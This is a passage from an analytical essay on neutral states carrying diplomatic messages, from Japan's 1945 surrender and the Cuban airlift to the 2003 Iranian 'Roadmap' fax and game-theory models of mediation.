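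### From July to December 2026

Fighting resumed in July, less than a month after the memorandum. Esmaeil Baghaei, the Iranian foreign ministry's spokesman, accused the United States of breaking every provision. He said messages were still passing through mediators, "including Pakistan and Qatar" (Xinhua's *Iran says exchange of messages with U.S. continues through mediators* (2026)).

On 2 August Trump said he had called off attacks because a deal covering the Strait of Hormuz and Iran's nuclear programme was taking shape. The next day a Russian news agency asked the Swiss foreign ministry whether it would host talks again. Its spokesperson, Pierre-Alain Eltschinger, said Switzerland was in contact with all the countries involved and would offer its good offices if the parties wished, but he would not discuss a venue (RIA Novosti's *Швейцария поддерживает контакты с США и Ираном, сообщил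 МИД страны* (2026)).

The embassy was only partly working again by then. A notice of 3 August from the Swiss Embassy in Tehran (2026) described consular services as limited "for technical reasons". Iranians could apply for some Swiss visas, in certain cases in person and by appointment.

The deal did not happen. In mid-October Iran rejected the latest US response to a proposal to end the conflict, and Trump threatened renewed military action (The National, *Trump threatens renewed military action against Iran*, 2026). In late November a US naval blockade was still in place. Trump threatened to sink ships that challenged it and to strike Iran again in 2027 if the nuclear talks failed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump threatens new Iran strikes in 2027 if nuclear talks fail*.

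Iran and the United States still exchange negotiating messages mainly through countries other than Switzerland. On 26 November, APA's *Iran's FM* (2026) reported Araghchi as saying that Qatari and Pakistani mediators were carrying "ideas and suggestions" between the two sides. Two days later, an Iranian envoy confirmed the contacts and described an exchange of proposals with the Qatari and Pakistani foreign ministers (Dunya News, *Iranian envoy confirms diplomatic contacts with US through Pakistan, Qatar*, 2026).

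Neither report credits the Swiss with any of this, but that is only weak evidence that their channel is no longer in use. The Iranians were talking about mediators, and the Swiss do not put forward proposals. The Swiss mandate is still in force, and they may be carrying formal notes that neither government wants to mention. If Trump carries out his threat, the Swiss ministry will have to decide for the third time in two years whether its diplomats can stay in Tehran.

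## Messages carried by neutral states in other conflicts

The messages Switzerland carried between Washington and Tehran in 2020 and 2026 are still secret, so it is hard to check how fast they moved or whether their wording changed. The messages about Japan's surrender in August 1945 are easier to check because the governments involved have published the notes and many related papers. The record is thinner for Cuba, the Falklands, Georgia and North Korea, but the messages were more varied.

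### Japan's offer of 10 August 1945

Late on 9 August, after two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war, Emperor Hirohito met his ministers in the palace bomb shelter. He decided to accept the Potsdam Declaration, the Allies' demand for surrender, on the one condition that they make no demand "which prejudices the prerogatives of His Majesty as a sovereign ruler". The National Security Archive, an American institute that publishes declassified records, quotes this wording from the intercepted offer.

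Japan sent the surrender offer through two neutral capitals the next day. Switzerland passed it to the United States and China, and Sweden to Britain and the Soviet Union. In Stockholm, the Swedish foreign minister, Östen Undén, urgently called in the British and Soviet envoys. The official English text had not yet come from Tokyo, so the Japanese legation had made its own translation. NZETC's *The Secretary of State for Dominion Affairs to the Prime Minister* (1945), a British telegram to New Zealand, gives both versions. The legation's translation asked the Allies not to seek a "change of sovereignty" of the emperor, which sounds like a request to keep him on the throne. The official text used the word "prerogatives", which covered his powers as well, and the Americans would not accept that wording.

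Shunichi Kase, the Japanese minister in Bern, went to the Swiss foreign ministry on the evening of 10 August 1945, according to Swissinfo. The US State Department's *The surrender of Japan* lists a telegram from the American minister in Stockholm as received in Washington at 11:45 a.m., and one from Leland Harrison, the American minister in Bern, at 5:29 p.m. Max Grässli, the Swiss chargé d'affaires in Washington, also delivered a formal note.

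The Americans already knew about the offer. They had been reading Japan's diplomatic cables for years and had intercepted it shortly before Tokyo broadcast it. President Harry Truman discussed it with his cabinet that day while officials drafted a reply.

### The Allied reply

On the morning of Saturday 11 August, a State Department official gave Grässli the reply from Secretary of State James Byrnes. In it, Byrnes stated that the emperor's authority would be subject to the Allied supreme commander. At 10:46 a.m. a senior colleague of the official telephoned Grässli to add that Washington expected "a prompt answer", as Matthews recorded in *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation*.

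The reply reached Bern at 9:05 p.m. local time, a little over four hours after that call. The historian Stephan Mertens traces the next steps from the Swiss files in *Franz Fassbind, Walter Stucki und die Kapitulation Japans 1945*. The Swiss foreign ministry got the text to Kase at 9:25, twenty minutes after it arrived, and he sent it to Japan before midnight. The Japanese radio station asked for a repeat, and confirmed at 9:35 the next morning that it had received the message correctly. The whole journey took about 17 hours.

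The Japanese government could have heard the reply much sooner on the radio. Byrnes wrote in the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* that American stations had been broadcasting the substance of both notes since noon on Saturday. Noon in Washington was 6 p.m. in Bern, so the broadcasts began three hours before the Swiss had anything to pass on. Byrnes wanted ordinary Japanese people to know about an offer their government had kept from them.

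The Japanese cabinet then argued over the reply for two days. According to the National Security Archive, its vagueness about the emperor's long-term future helped those who wanted peace, because they could read it as leaving the question to the Japanese. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa thinks an explicit promise of a constitutional monarchy might have ended the war two or three days earlier. On either view, the wording of the reply mattered far more than how quickly the Swiss could deliver it.

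### 14 August, hour by hour

A false alarm preceded the acceptance. On the morning of 14 August, Walter Stucki, the senior official in the Swiss foreign ministry, told Harrison by telephone that a coded message for the Japanese legation had just arrived. Harrison cabled Washington, and the White House press secretary, Charles Ross, told reporters that the wait should end that day. An hour later the Swiss legation in Washington learned that the morning's cables did not contain "the answer awaited by the whole world". *America at war! (1941-1945)*, an online collection, reprints the telegrams and a newspaper report of the confusion.

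Stucki meant to help, but he could not read the Japanese cipher and knew only that a message had arrived. By the time this news reached the White House, the message was being described as Japan's surrender. According to Mertens, the Japanese in Bern were still denying at 2:30 p.m. that they had the answer. Ross spoke to reporters more than an hour later.

| Time in Bern | Time in Washington | Event |
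|---|---|---|
| 11:00 a.m. | 5:00 a.m. | Harrison reports Stucki's call about a coded message |
| 3:52 p.m. | 9:52 a.m. | Ross announces that the reply is expected that day |
| 4:59 p.m. | 10:59 a.m. | The Swiss legation in Washington learns that it was a false alarm |
| About 6:00 p.m. | About noon | American codebreakers receive the intercepted acceptance |
| 6:50 p.m. | 12:50 p.m. | Kase tells Stucki that the answer has come and needs decoding |
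| 8:10 p.m. | 2:10 p.m. | Kase hands over the text |
| 8:25 p.m. | 2:25 p.m. | Stucki gives it to Harrison |
| 9:12 p.m. | 3:12 p.m. | The Swiss telegraph it to their legation in Washington |
| 9:22 p.m. | 3:22 p.m. | The New York station has the full text |
| 1:00 a.m. | 7:00 p.m. | Truman reads it to the press |

The Swiss passed on Japan's reply to the Potsdam Declaration unaltered. Their telegram from Bern, in Dodis' *Übergabe der japanischen Antwort zur Potsdamer Deklaration* (1997), matches word for word what Truman read aloud in the Truman Library (1945) transcript, apart from details such as capital letters, although the text passed through two ciphers and a typist on the way. The typist, Ruth Leonard, recalled in American Heritage (1995) that the decoded text referred to an imperial "recript". Nobody at the legation knew the word, and she correctly guessed that it should be "rescript".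 She also addressed the covering letter to Joseph Byrnes instead of James Byrnes.

The Americans had again read the message first. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the American Women Codebreakers of WWII Helped Win the War*, Virginia Aderholt, who headed an Army language unit, deciphered and translated it. The Americans had the cable about two hours before Kase gave the text to the Swiss, but Truman still waited for the Swiss note before making an announcement. An intercepted cable could show American officials what Japan had decided, but it was not addressed to them, and Japan could have changed its mind until Kase signed the text over to the Swiss.

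Swiss accounts have tended to overstate Switzerland's role in Japan's surrender. In the autumn of 1945 the writer Franz Fassbind prepared a radio programme on the surrender with Stucki as its hero. Swiss radio had promised Stucki to broadcast nothing he disliked, and he read the script and asked for corrections. Mertens points out that Switzerland badly needed the good publicity, because the Allies were angry about its wartime trade with Germany. The Swiss carried the notes quickly and accurately, but the two governments would have understood each other that week without them, because Tokyo radio broadcast the offer and American radio broadcast the reply.

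### The wartime messages that fared badly

The same channel was much slower on routine business. In September 1943 the United States sent the Swiss in Tokyo two telegrams about the *Teia Maru*, a ship repatriating civilians from Asia. The ship left Shanghai on 20 September, a day early. One telegram, sent on the 17th, arrived too late for the Swiss to raise it effectively with the Japanese. The other, sent on the 14th, reached them five days after the ship had sailed (Harrison, 1943, *The Minister in Switzerland (Harrison) to the Secretary of State*). It took eleven days to cover a route that took 17 hours in August 1945, when staff in Bern were standing by day and night.

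Complaints sent through the Swiss were no more effective. On 29 May 1945 Washington protested about the conditions in which American prisoners worked in Japan. The answer is dated 21 August, a week after the surrender. Harrison reported that the Japanese foreign ministry had investigated, found that the prisoners did not work under such conditions, and asked where the Americans had got their information. The Swiss could hardly check for themselves. Despite repeated efforts, they visited only two prisoner-of-war camps in Japan that year, mainly because the authorities were reluctant to let inspectors travel through bombed areas.

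Lists of names got through much more easily. In July 1945 alone, the Swiss legation received 39 lists of prisoners and the dead, with 3,776 names, according to another telegram by Harrison (1945). Japan lost nothing by handing over a list, but answering the protest honestly would have meant admitting to a crime.

Japan's unofficial peace feelers failed. In April 1945 "officials of very high rank" in Tokyo gave their views to the Swedish minister, Widar Bagge. *The Minister in Sweden (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* reports that the Swedish foreign ministry believed they wanted him to pass these views on to London and Washington. Other Japanese approached the Vatican and American intelligence officers in Lisbon, Bern and Wiesbaden. A study in CIA records found that most of these approaches were local initiatives with at most tacit approval from Tokyo, and that they did not lead to the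 August notes, though they may have helped each side see what terms were possible.

In July 1945, Japan tried to get the Soviet Union, then still neutral towards it, to help end the war. Its ambassador in Moscow, Naotake Sato, told his government that he saw no point in approaching the Soviets without a "concrete and definite plan". The foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, replied that it was hard to settle on terms at home all at once. No intermediary could have solved this problem, because Japan had not yet decided what terms to propose.

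### Cuba, 1961 to 2015

The United States informed Cuba on 4 January 1961 that it had broken off relations. It asked the Swiss ambassador in Washington for help on 5 January, and on 6 January a Swiss ambassador was acting for it in Havana. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Swiss protecting power mandates for the United States and Cuba* (2023), Czechoslovakia, which Cuba had chosen as its own protecting power, had never done the job before, so the Swiss ambassador explained it to his Czechoslovak colleague. Such help was unusual in the Cold War, but Switzerland had a practical interest in both countries' representation working.

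During the missile crisis of October 1962, Ambassador Emil Stadelhofer got the telephoned American message to Fidel Castro within an hour. Accounts usually describe it as a notice that American aircraft might photograph the island at night by the light of flares, which Cuban gunners should not mistake for bombs. Castro needed only to pass this information to his air defences, which he had a strong reason to do. He did not have to answer or agree to anything.

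The Swiss foreign ministry now writes that Switzerland "mediated" in 1962, which overstates its role. The United States settled the missile crisis with the Soviet Union, bypassing Castro. When Washington wanted to put a political proposal to Castro, it used Brazil and disguised the proposal as a Brazilian idea. This required a state willing to present the proposal as its own, and the preparations took too long. The Brazilian envoy reached Havana on 29 October, a day after the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had agreed to remove the missiles.

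In later years, Stadelhofer did more than carry messages. In 1964 he prevented a Cuban takeover of the old American embassy. In the autumn of 1965 Castro announced that Cubans with relatives in the United States could leave from the port of Camarioca, and exiles in Florida set out in small boats to fetch them. President Lyndon Johnson said the United States would take anyone who came. Both governments soon wanted an orderly alternative to the boats, and Stadelhofer negotiated one with the Cubans in about a month. The memorandum of November 1965 provided for flights from Varadero to Miami for 3,000 to 4,000 people a month and gave priority to close relatives of Cubans already in the United States.

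The airlift went ahead although the governments had not settled whether to include political prisoners, as Washington wanted. It ran until 1973 and brought more than a quarter of a million people to the United States. It probably helped more people than anything else a protecting power did in the Cold War. Stadelhofer could negotiate because both sides already wanted the flights, and what remained to settle was mostly numbers, dates and the order of names on a list.

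The United States and Cuba also used protecting powers to conclude an anti-hijacking agreement in February 1973. Dozens of Americans had forced airliners to fly to Cuba, which had become a nuisance to both governments. Each promised to return hijackers or put them on trial. Because they had no diplomatic relations, they exchanged notes through the Swiss in Havana and the Czechoslovaks in Washington. The Swiss had no means of enforcing the agreement, and Castro renounced it in October 1976 after a bomb killed all 73 people on a Cuban airliner, an attack he blamed on the CIA.

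From 1977 the Americans and Cubans had their own diplomats in each other's capitals, so the Swiss had much less to carry. The secret talks that led to the restoration of relations began in 2013. Canada, not Switzerland, hosted most of them, and the Vatican helped to conclude them. In January 2015 John Kerry, the American secretary of state, wrote to express his "deep gratitude" to the Swiss, who had represented American interests in Cuba for 54 years. The Swiss mandates ended on 20 July.

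### The Falklands War, 1982

Britain broke off relations with Argentina when Argentine troops landed on the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982. Switzerland took over British interests in Buenos Aires, and Brazil took over Argentine interests in London. Brazil supported Argentina's claim to the islands, so it was not neutral in the Swiss sense, but its good relations with Britain let it do the job. The United States, Peru and the UN secretary-general all tried and failed to settle the war, but Switzerland and Brazil did not try.

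On 23 April 1982, during the Falklands War, Britain warned Argentina through the Swiss embassy in Buenos Aires that any Argentine warship or military aircraft that threatened the British force, anywhere in the South Atlantic, would meet "the appropriate response". The warning applied beyond the exclusion zone of 200 nautical miles that Britain had already declared around the islands. On 2 May a British submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano* outside the zone, killing 323 men.

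Critics in Britain argued for years that the General Belgrano had been entitled to think itself safe where it was. The Argentine navy seems to have understood the warning better than they did. Rear Admiral Gualter Allara, who commanded the ships at sea, later said that after the message of 23 April the whole South Atlantic was an operational theatre for both sides. The message arrived in time and the right people understood it, but 323 men still died when the ship was sunk. Britain had sent it partly to discourage attacks and partly to keep its own freedom to strike first, and its successful delivery served both purposes.

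After the Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June, Britain asked Argentina through the Swiss to confirm that it considered all hostilities over. Confirming this would have meant accepting defeat in writing, and the junta never formally answered. Britain sent most of its 11,000 or so prisoners home within days but kept about 600, many of them officers and specialists, while it waited. In mid-July, still without a formal answer, it concluded that the fighting had ended and released them.

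In July 1984, British and Argentine officials met in Bern for talks that Switzerland and Brazil had helped to set up. The intermediaries had worked out beforehand how to get past the question of who owned the Falkland Islands. Argentina would raise it, Britain would reply that it was not prepared to discuss it, and the two sides would move on to trade and flights. But at the meeting, the Argentines refused to move on without some prospect of discussing sovereignty later, and the talks collapsed by the second day. Each government had apparently understood the formula differently when it approved it. Because they had agreed on it through intermediaries, neither had heard the other explain what it meant. The two countries did not restore relations until 1990, after talking directly.

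### Russia and Georgia since 2009

Switzerland is publicly known to have carried hardly any messages under its mandates between Russia and Georgia. The two countries have little need of an intermediary, because their own diplomats staff the interests sections and can deliver routine notes themselves. From December 2012 the two governments also had special representatives, Grigory Karasin and Zurab Abashidze, who first met in Switzerland and then regularly in Prague.

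Switzerland's main achievement between Russia and Georgia came from a separate mediation, which Swissinfo's *Adjusting to the changing face of conflicts* credits with helping to clear the last obstacles to Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Russia had been trying to join since 1993, and Georgia, as a member, could block it. Georgia wanted customs monitoring on the borders of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, but Russia had recognised the two breakaway regions as independent after the 2008 war and did not consider these borders Georgian.

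In 2011 Switzerland drafted a compromise between Russia and Georgia. A neutral private company would monitor goods entering and leaving three trade corridors, which the agreement identified by map coordinates so that neither side had to name the disputed territories. Russia and Georgia signed that November, after about eight months of talks, and Russia joined the World Trade Organization in August 2012.

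Switzerland was a full mediator here, since it proposed the solution. The mediation depended on a deadline, because Russia wanted its membership approved at a meeting that December, and on pressure on Georgia from Western governments that wanted Russia to join. Georgia signed the monitoring contract with the company only in December 2017 and Russia in May 2018, and the monitoring system was still not working years later. Russia already had the membership it had bargained for, and Switzerland could not make it move faster.

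The mediation does not seem to have damaged the mandates, though Fischer's warning might suggest it would. The Swiss still held both more than a decade later. This may be because they limited the talks to trade.

### Sweden in Pyongyang

Sweden opened an embassy in North Korea in 1975, decades before most Western countries, and has represented the United States and several other governments there. Swissinfo once counted nine Swedish mandates, all of them in North Korea, when Switzerland had seven. The United States can also talk to North Korea through the North Korean mission to the United Nations in New York, so it needs Sweden less for carrying messages than for visiting detained Americans.

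Sweden's success as an intermediary for the United States has depended entirely on North Korea's cooperation. In 2009 North Korea arrested two American journalists, Laura Ling and Euna Lee, near the Chinese border. The Swedish ambassador, Mats Foyer, visited them several times, and Sweden kept their families and the State Department informed of their condition for months. But North Korea wanted a visit from a prominent American in return for releasing them, which Sweden could not provide. They went home that August, after former President Bill Clinton flew to Pyongyang to collect them.

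North Korea arrested Otto Warmbier, a 21-year-old student, in January 2016 for allegedly stealing a propaganda poster. A Swedish diplomat saw him on 2 March, two weeks before a court sentenced him to 15 years of hard labour. Sweden had an ambassador in Pyongyang throughout his detention, but North Korea refused every further Swedish request for a visit. US officials learned only in June 2017, from North Korean diplomats in New York, that Warmbier had been in a coma for more than a year. He died six days after he got home.

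Sweden's diplomats left Pyongyang in August 2020, after North Korea's pandemic rules had made it almost impossible to replace them, and stayed away for four years. During their absence, in July 2023, an American soldier, Travis King, ran across the border from South Korea while on a guided tour. North Korea held him for 71 days and then expelled him. Swedish officials escorted him across the border into China, where American diplomats were waiting, and the White House thanked Sweden for acting as protecting power.

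The two cases suggest that an embassy matters less than one might expect. Sweden had diplomats in Pyongyang when Warmbier was detained, but could not find out that he was in a coma. It was able to bring King out even though it had no diplomats there, because North Korea wanted to be rid of him. But if North Korea had decided to keep King, nobody from Sweden could have visited him regularly.

### Which messages travelled well

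The messages that worked best were short and factual, and told the recipient exactly what to do or expect. Japan's acceptance in 1945 had two numbered points. The notice about flares in 1962 and the naval warning of 1982 each took only a sentence or two. A short text is quicker to encode and gives translators and typists fewer chances to make mistakes.

What the recipient would have to give up seems to predict the result better than how the sender wrote the message. Britain's question in June 1982 was clear but got no formal answer, and the American complaint about prisoners in 1945 was also clear but got a denial. An honest reply to either would have been humiliating or incriminating. Byrnes's reply to Japan was vague on the most important point, but it worked because the emperor wanted to accept and could use the vagueness to persuade others. The vague formula of 1984 failed because neither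 side in Bern was looking for a reason to agree.

Neutral states helped most when both governments already wanted the same practical result, as with the Cuban airlift. They also did well at delivering news that the recipient could believe without losing anything and that might be dangerous to ignore. These cases probably make neutral states look more effective than they were, since governments are quicker to publicise a message that ended a war than one that arrived too late.

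| Case | Carrier | How fast | What the carrier added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's acceptance, 1945 | Switzerland | Under 5 hours from Kase to Truman's announcement | Early notice, which caused a false alarm | Japan surrendered |
| Complaint about prisoners in Japan, 1945 | Switzerland | 12 weeks to an answer | Requests to visit camps, mostly unsuccessful | Denial, after the war had ended |
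| Notice to Castro, 1962 | Switzerland | Within an hour | Confirmation of delivery | A smaller risk of a mistaken clash |
| Cuban airlift, 1965 | Switzerland | About a month | Negotiated the details | More than 250,000 people left Cuba by air |
| Hijacking agreement, 1973 | Switzerland and Czechoslovakia | About three months | Exchanged the notes | In force until Cuba withdrew |
| British naval warning, 1982 | Switzerland | Nine days before the sinking | Nothing known | Understood, but 323 men died |
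| British question about the end of hostilities, 1982 | Switzerland | No formal answer | Nothing known | Britain released the last prisoners anyway |
| Russia's entry to the WTO, 2011 | Switzerland, as mediator | About eight months | Proposed the terms | Russia joined; the monitoring stalled |
| Otto Warmbier, 2016–17 | Sweden | No access for 15 months | Repeated requests for visits | North Korea sent him home in a coma |
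| Travis King, 2023 | Sweden | 71 days | An escort to China | Returned to the United States |

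## Why a relayed message is believed or doubted

A government that receives a note through a neutral embassy has to judge whether the note is authorised, meaning that it comes from people who can commit the other government, and whether it is sincere. Washington had little trouble judging either when Japan accepted the surrender terms in August 1945, because the Americans had already intercepted the text and Japan had little left to gain from a trick.

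An ambassador who relays a message should be able to confirm that it is authorised, because he knows who gave it to him. He is much less able to judge whether it is sincere, since a foreign minister who is lying to the enemy government will lie to him too. But even authorisation can remain in dispute. In 2003 the Swiss ambassador in Tehran sent Washington a proposal for talks between the United States and Iran, and people who worked on Iran at the time still disagreed years later about whose proposal it was.

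### The "Roadmap" of May 2003

Tim Guldimann, the Swiss ambassador to Iran, faxed the State Department a one-page document called "Roadmap" on 4 May 2003, a few weeks after the American invasion of Iraq. His cover letter explained where the document came from. *Iran's 'Golden Offer' of 2003* (2020) reprints a version of the text.

The document lists each country's aims. Iran wanted the United States to lift all sanctions, stop counting it in the "axis of evil", accept its security interests in the region and let it have peaceful nuclear technology. It also wanted action against the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an armed Iranian opposition group then based in Iraq. The United States wanted Iran to be fully transparent about weapons of mass destruction, act against al-Qaeda members in Iran and help stabilise Iraq. It also wanted Iran to stop material support for Palestinian groups such as Hamas, push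 the Lebanese movement Hezbollah towards ordinary politics, and accept a two-state solution between Israel and the Palestinians.

The two governments were to start by issuing matching public statements that they had always been ready for direct talks. At a first meeting, perhaps in Paris, they would agree on opening steps. For example, the United States might declare that Iran did not belong to the "axis of evil", and Iran might do more against al-Qaeda. Three working groups would then deal with disarmament, regional security and economic cooperation.

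In the text, each side agreed only that the other could put its aims on the agenda. Even that was a lot for Iran to put on paper. Journalists later called the text a "grand bargain", and some went further than its wording and wrote that Iran had offered to accept Israel. Flynt Leverett, who worked on the Middle East at the National Security Council until 2003, compared it to the Chinese messages that passed through Pakistan in 1971 and led to President Nixon's visit to Beijing. He made the comparison in Frontline's *The "Grand Bargain" Fax*, a set of interviews from 2007 with people on both sides of the argument.

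### Who was said to have approved it

Ambassador Guldimann's cover letter became public in February 2007, when the Washington Post printed it with Glenn Kessler's article *2003 Memo Says Iranian Leaders Backed Talks*. Guldimann had worked on the text with Sadegh Kharrazi, Iran's ambassador in Paris. Kharrazi was the foreign minister's nephew, and his sister was married to a son of the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to Kessler (2007), Kharrazi said he had gone "through every word of this paper" with Khamenei, President Mohammad Khatami and the foreign minister.

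The historian Gareth Porter reconstructs the dates from the letter. Kharrazi and Guldimann wrote a first draft during a long discussion on 21 April. Kharrazi then met the three leaders twice, for four hours in all, and reported that they agreed with "85%-90%" of it. The president and the foreign minister had no objections, but Khamenei had reservations about some points. On 2 May Kharrazi asked Guldimann for what he called minor changes, mostly about the Middle East peace process. Porter (2007) explains in *Rove Said to Have Received 2003 Iranian Proposal* that the draft listed acceptance of an Arab League peace plan among the American aims, while the final text mentioned only the two-state approach. The version reprinted in *Iran's 'Golden Offer' of 2003* still has the Arab League wording, so it is probably the earlier draft.

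Kharrazi asked Guldimann to pass the paper "very confidentially" to someone very senior in the State Department and find out the American reaction. He added that if the initiative failed and word of Iran's new flexibility got out, the country's leaders would not be bound by it.

Guldimann added his own opinion that "there is a strong will of the regime to tackle the problem". But everything in the letter about what the three leaders thought came from Kharrazi. Washington needed to know what Khamenei thought, and Guldimann could vouch only for what Kharrazi had told him, not for what Khamenei had told Kharrazi.

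### Why Washington doubted whose words they were

Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, told Frontline that the Swiss ambassador was so keen to improve relations that American officials wondered "where the Iranian message ended and the Swiss message may begin". They suspected he had "added a little bit". The fax also did not match what Iranian intelligence officials were telling the Americans face to face, so they gave it little weight.

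Michael Rubin, who then worked on Iran at the Pentagon, went much further. In Middle East Forum's *The Guldimann Memorandum*, he calls the Iranian offer a fraud and the text Guldimann's own work. He points out that it had no signature or official letterhead, and argues that governments do not send proposals they partly disagree with and that Guldimann did not know which 10 or 15 percent Iran's leaders disputed. The two governments were also already talking. Javad Zarif, then Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, was meeting American diplomats in Geneva that same month, and the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, was carrying messages.

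Patrick Clawson of the Washington Institute, a research centre, doubted Kharrazi himself. He told Frontline that Iran had once dismissed Kharrazi from his post as a deputy foreign minister for unauthorised contacts with Americans. Clawson thought the contacts had probably been authorised, and that Tehran could therefore disown Kharrazi whenever it liked. American officials remembered the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, when Washington had dealt with seemingly official Iranians whom Tehran could later disavow.

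The missing letterhead is one of the weaker objections, because a government that wants to be able to deny a proposal will leave it off. The scholar Vali Nasr made a similar argument to Frontline about the roundabout route. He said Iran had cooperated with the United States over Afghanistan, and President Bush had then put it in the "axis of evil". Reformers in Tehran were therefore taking a huge risk by trying again, and would want some sign of interest before committing themselves. The precautions that let Iran disown the paper also made it hard for Washington to tell whether it was Iranian.

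The figure of 85 to 90 percent is more awkward because it sounds like Iran's leaders were commenting on somebody else's draft, not making an offer. But it referred to the draft of 21 April, and Kharrazi came back with specific changes, which suggests that someone in Tehran cared about the wording. Barbara Slavin, a journalist who wrote a book on the two countries, replied to Rubin that Kharrazi wrote the text with Guldimann, that Zarif edited it and that Khamenei was among the leaders who approved it. Rubin answered that her sources had misled her.

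### What those involved have said since

Iranian accounts differ on whether the country's leaders approved the proposal. Mohammad Ali Abtahi, a vice-president under Khatami, told Frontline it was not clear whether all levels of the leadership had agreed. Hossein Shariatmadari, who edits the hardline newspaper Kayhan, was certain that Khamenei had not approved it and was "a bit suspicious that the Swiss ambassador wrote that fax himself". A hawkish former Pentagon official shared his suspicion of Guldimann, though neither of them much wanted the talks to happen. Gary Sick, who had worked on Iran in the White House under Carter and Reagan, said he had talked to the people who drafted the proposal, and that they had revised it twice and shown it to all the key leaders. This is the best evidence that the leadership backed the proposal, but it comes from people with a stake in it.

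Kharrazi later lost his post in Paris. He told the news agency AFP that he favoured negotiating with the United States and had "paid the price", the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis noted in *Iran's May 2003 Offer* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006). An envoy who favoured negotiating might well persuade his leaders to try something bold, but he might also overstate their interest to a Swiss ambassador.

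Doubts about who wrote the proposal do not seem to have been the main reason for the American silence. In 2004 an American official told the Financial Times that the administration did not doubt the proposal was authentic, according to American Thinker (2008). Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser in 2003, told Congress she did not remember seeing it. Leverett says that Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told him he "couldn't sell it at the White House" (The Nation's *Is the Bush Administration Lying About Iran?*). Yet some officials under Powell took the fax seriously enough to use it in a memo urging him to pursue a grand bargain (Arms Control Wonk's *Six Party Deal* (2007)). John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, told Frontline he had advised Powell against the idea because he thought Iran would never give up its nuclear capability and only wanted to gain time.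 His objection did not depend on whether Khamenei had approved the proposal.

Washington could also have checked easily by having a diplomat ask Zarif in Geneva whether the paper came from Tehran. No published account mentions anyone doing so, and Washington never replied to the fax. Instead, the administration complained to the Swiss. Leverett told the news agency IPS that the complaint came only a few days after the fax, and the State Department accused the Swiss foreign ministry of overstepping its mandate. Swissinfo reported that Bolton later said Washington had seriously considered asking another country to represent it in Iran.

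The complaint was only half right, because passing an Iranian paper to Washington was part of Guldimann's job. But he had also helped to write the paper and vouched for the sincerity of the people behind it. According to Trita Parsi, a former congressional aide, he also had a congressman take a second copy to the White House. A reader in Washington could no longer tell his roles apart. If he had forwarded Kharrazi's text unchanged, Armitage would have had much less to wonder about.

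### Cheap talk

Even if Khamenei had confirmed the Roadmap in person, Bolton would still have asked whether he meant it. Game theorists study this problem as "cheap talk", which Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, defines as communication that can affect payoffs only by changing what someone does. Mobilising an army, by contrast, is a costly signal, because it raises the risk of war and a bluffing government would hesitate to do it.

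Cheap talk works well when both sides want the same thing. Two people trying to meet, for example, have no reason to mislead each other about where. The American notice to Castro about flares in 1962 was this kind of message.

It works badly in bargaining. *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) shows why with a small example adapted from the political scientist James Fearon. Suppose two countries, A and B, are dividing 100 square kilometres of land, and A has a 40% chance of winning it all in a war. The fighting itself would cause A losses equivalent to 10 square kilometres, and B losses equivalent to either 10 or 50, with equal probability. Only B knows which.

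If B is tough, war would cost it 10. It then expects to end up with 50 by fighting (a 60% chance of 100, minus 10), so it will accept any offer of 50 or more. If B is weak, war would cost it 50, and it will accept any offer of 10 or more. A can demand 50 for itself, which B will accept in either case. If A demands 90 instead, it gets 90 when B is weak and a war worth 30 to A when B is tough, an average of 60. A therefore demands 90, and the two countries go to war half the time.

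If A knew whether B was weak or tough, it could make an offer that B would accept, and there would be no war. But a weak B gets 10 if it admits it is weak and 50 if A believes it is tough. It will therefore always claim to be tough, and A learns nothing from the claim.

Private threats can be credible. Trager (2010) argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a threat changes how the other side sees the sender's general intentions, which can be dangerous for the sender. So a government that threatens anyway shows that it cares about the issue. The argument covers both private and public threats, so it can apply to a note carried by a third party.

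### Why a biased mediator may be believed

A mediator might help solve the problem by telling A what kind of opponent it faces, and Kydd models when A would believe her. In the model, the mediator has her own information about B, which is right more often than wrong, and she wants the two sides to reach an agreement. She may also favour one of them. After she speaks, A makes an offer, and B accepts it or fights.

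When state A is deciding how much to offer its enemy, B, it will not believe a mediator who cares only about peace. Such a mediator always wants A to make a generous offer, because generous offers make war less likely, so she will say that B is ready to fight whether she thinks so or not. A mediator who favours A wants peace too, but she also wants A to keep as much as possible, so she would tell A if she thought B was bluffing. A therefore has reason to listen when she warns it to give way.

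Kydd illustrates this with two warnings. During the Falklands crisis of 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to tell Argentina's leader, General Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig admitted that his sympathies were with Britain, and he would have wanted Argentina to believe it even if it were false. In 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously. Milošević gave way, and Kydd thinks he believed the warning because Russia was on Serbia's side. Kydd notes that other scholars doubt how much the threat of invasion mattered.

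The mediator's bias toward A must also be limited. If she wants A to concede nothing even when A would rather compromise, A cannot trust her reassurances either.

Kydd himself says that the model does not fit a courier with no information of its own, because if the mediator believes what B tells her and A believes the mediator, B has every reason to bluff to the mediator as well. A courier who delivers a sealed note is also claiming only that B says it will fight. Kydd's argument does apply to everything an ambassador adds to the note, however, and it explains the trouble with Guldimann's cover letter. Guldimann was known to want better relations and would probably have found "a strong will" in Tehran on fairly thin evidence, so Washington could learn little from his saying so. Edouard Brunner's advice in 1980 that the Americans should find a better channel than the Swiss one was more credible,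 because it went against his own country's interest.

### When shuttling messages adds anything to direct talk

Kydd assumes that the mediator already knows something. Fey and Ramsay ask what happens if she has to learn it from the two sides, as a courier does. In their model, neither country knows how much the other minds fighting, and either can always refuse a settlement and fight. The mediator has no information of her own, cannot check what she hears, and cannot reward or punish anyone. The model allows almost anything else. The mediator can be neutral or biased, and can carry any number of messages, in public or in private.

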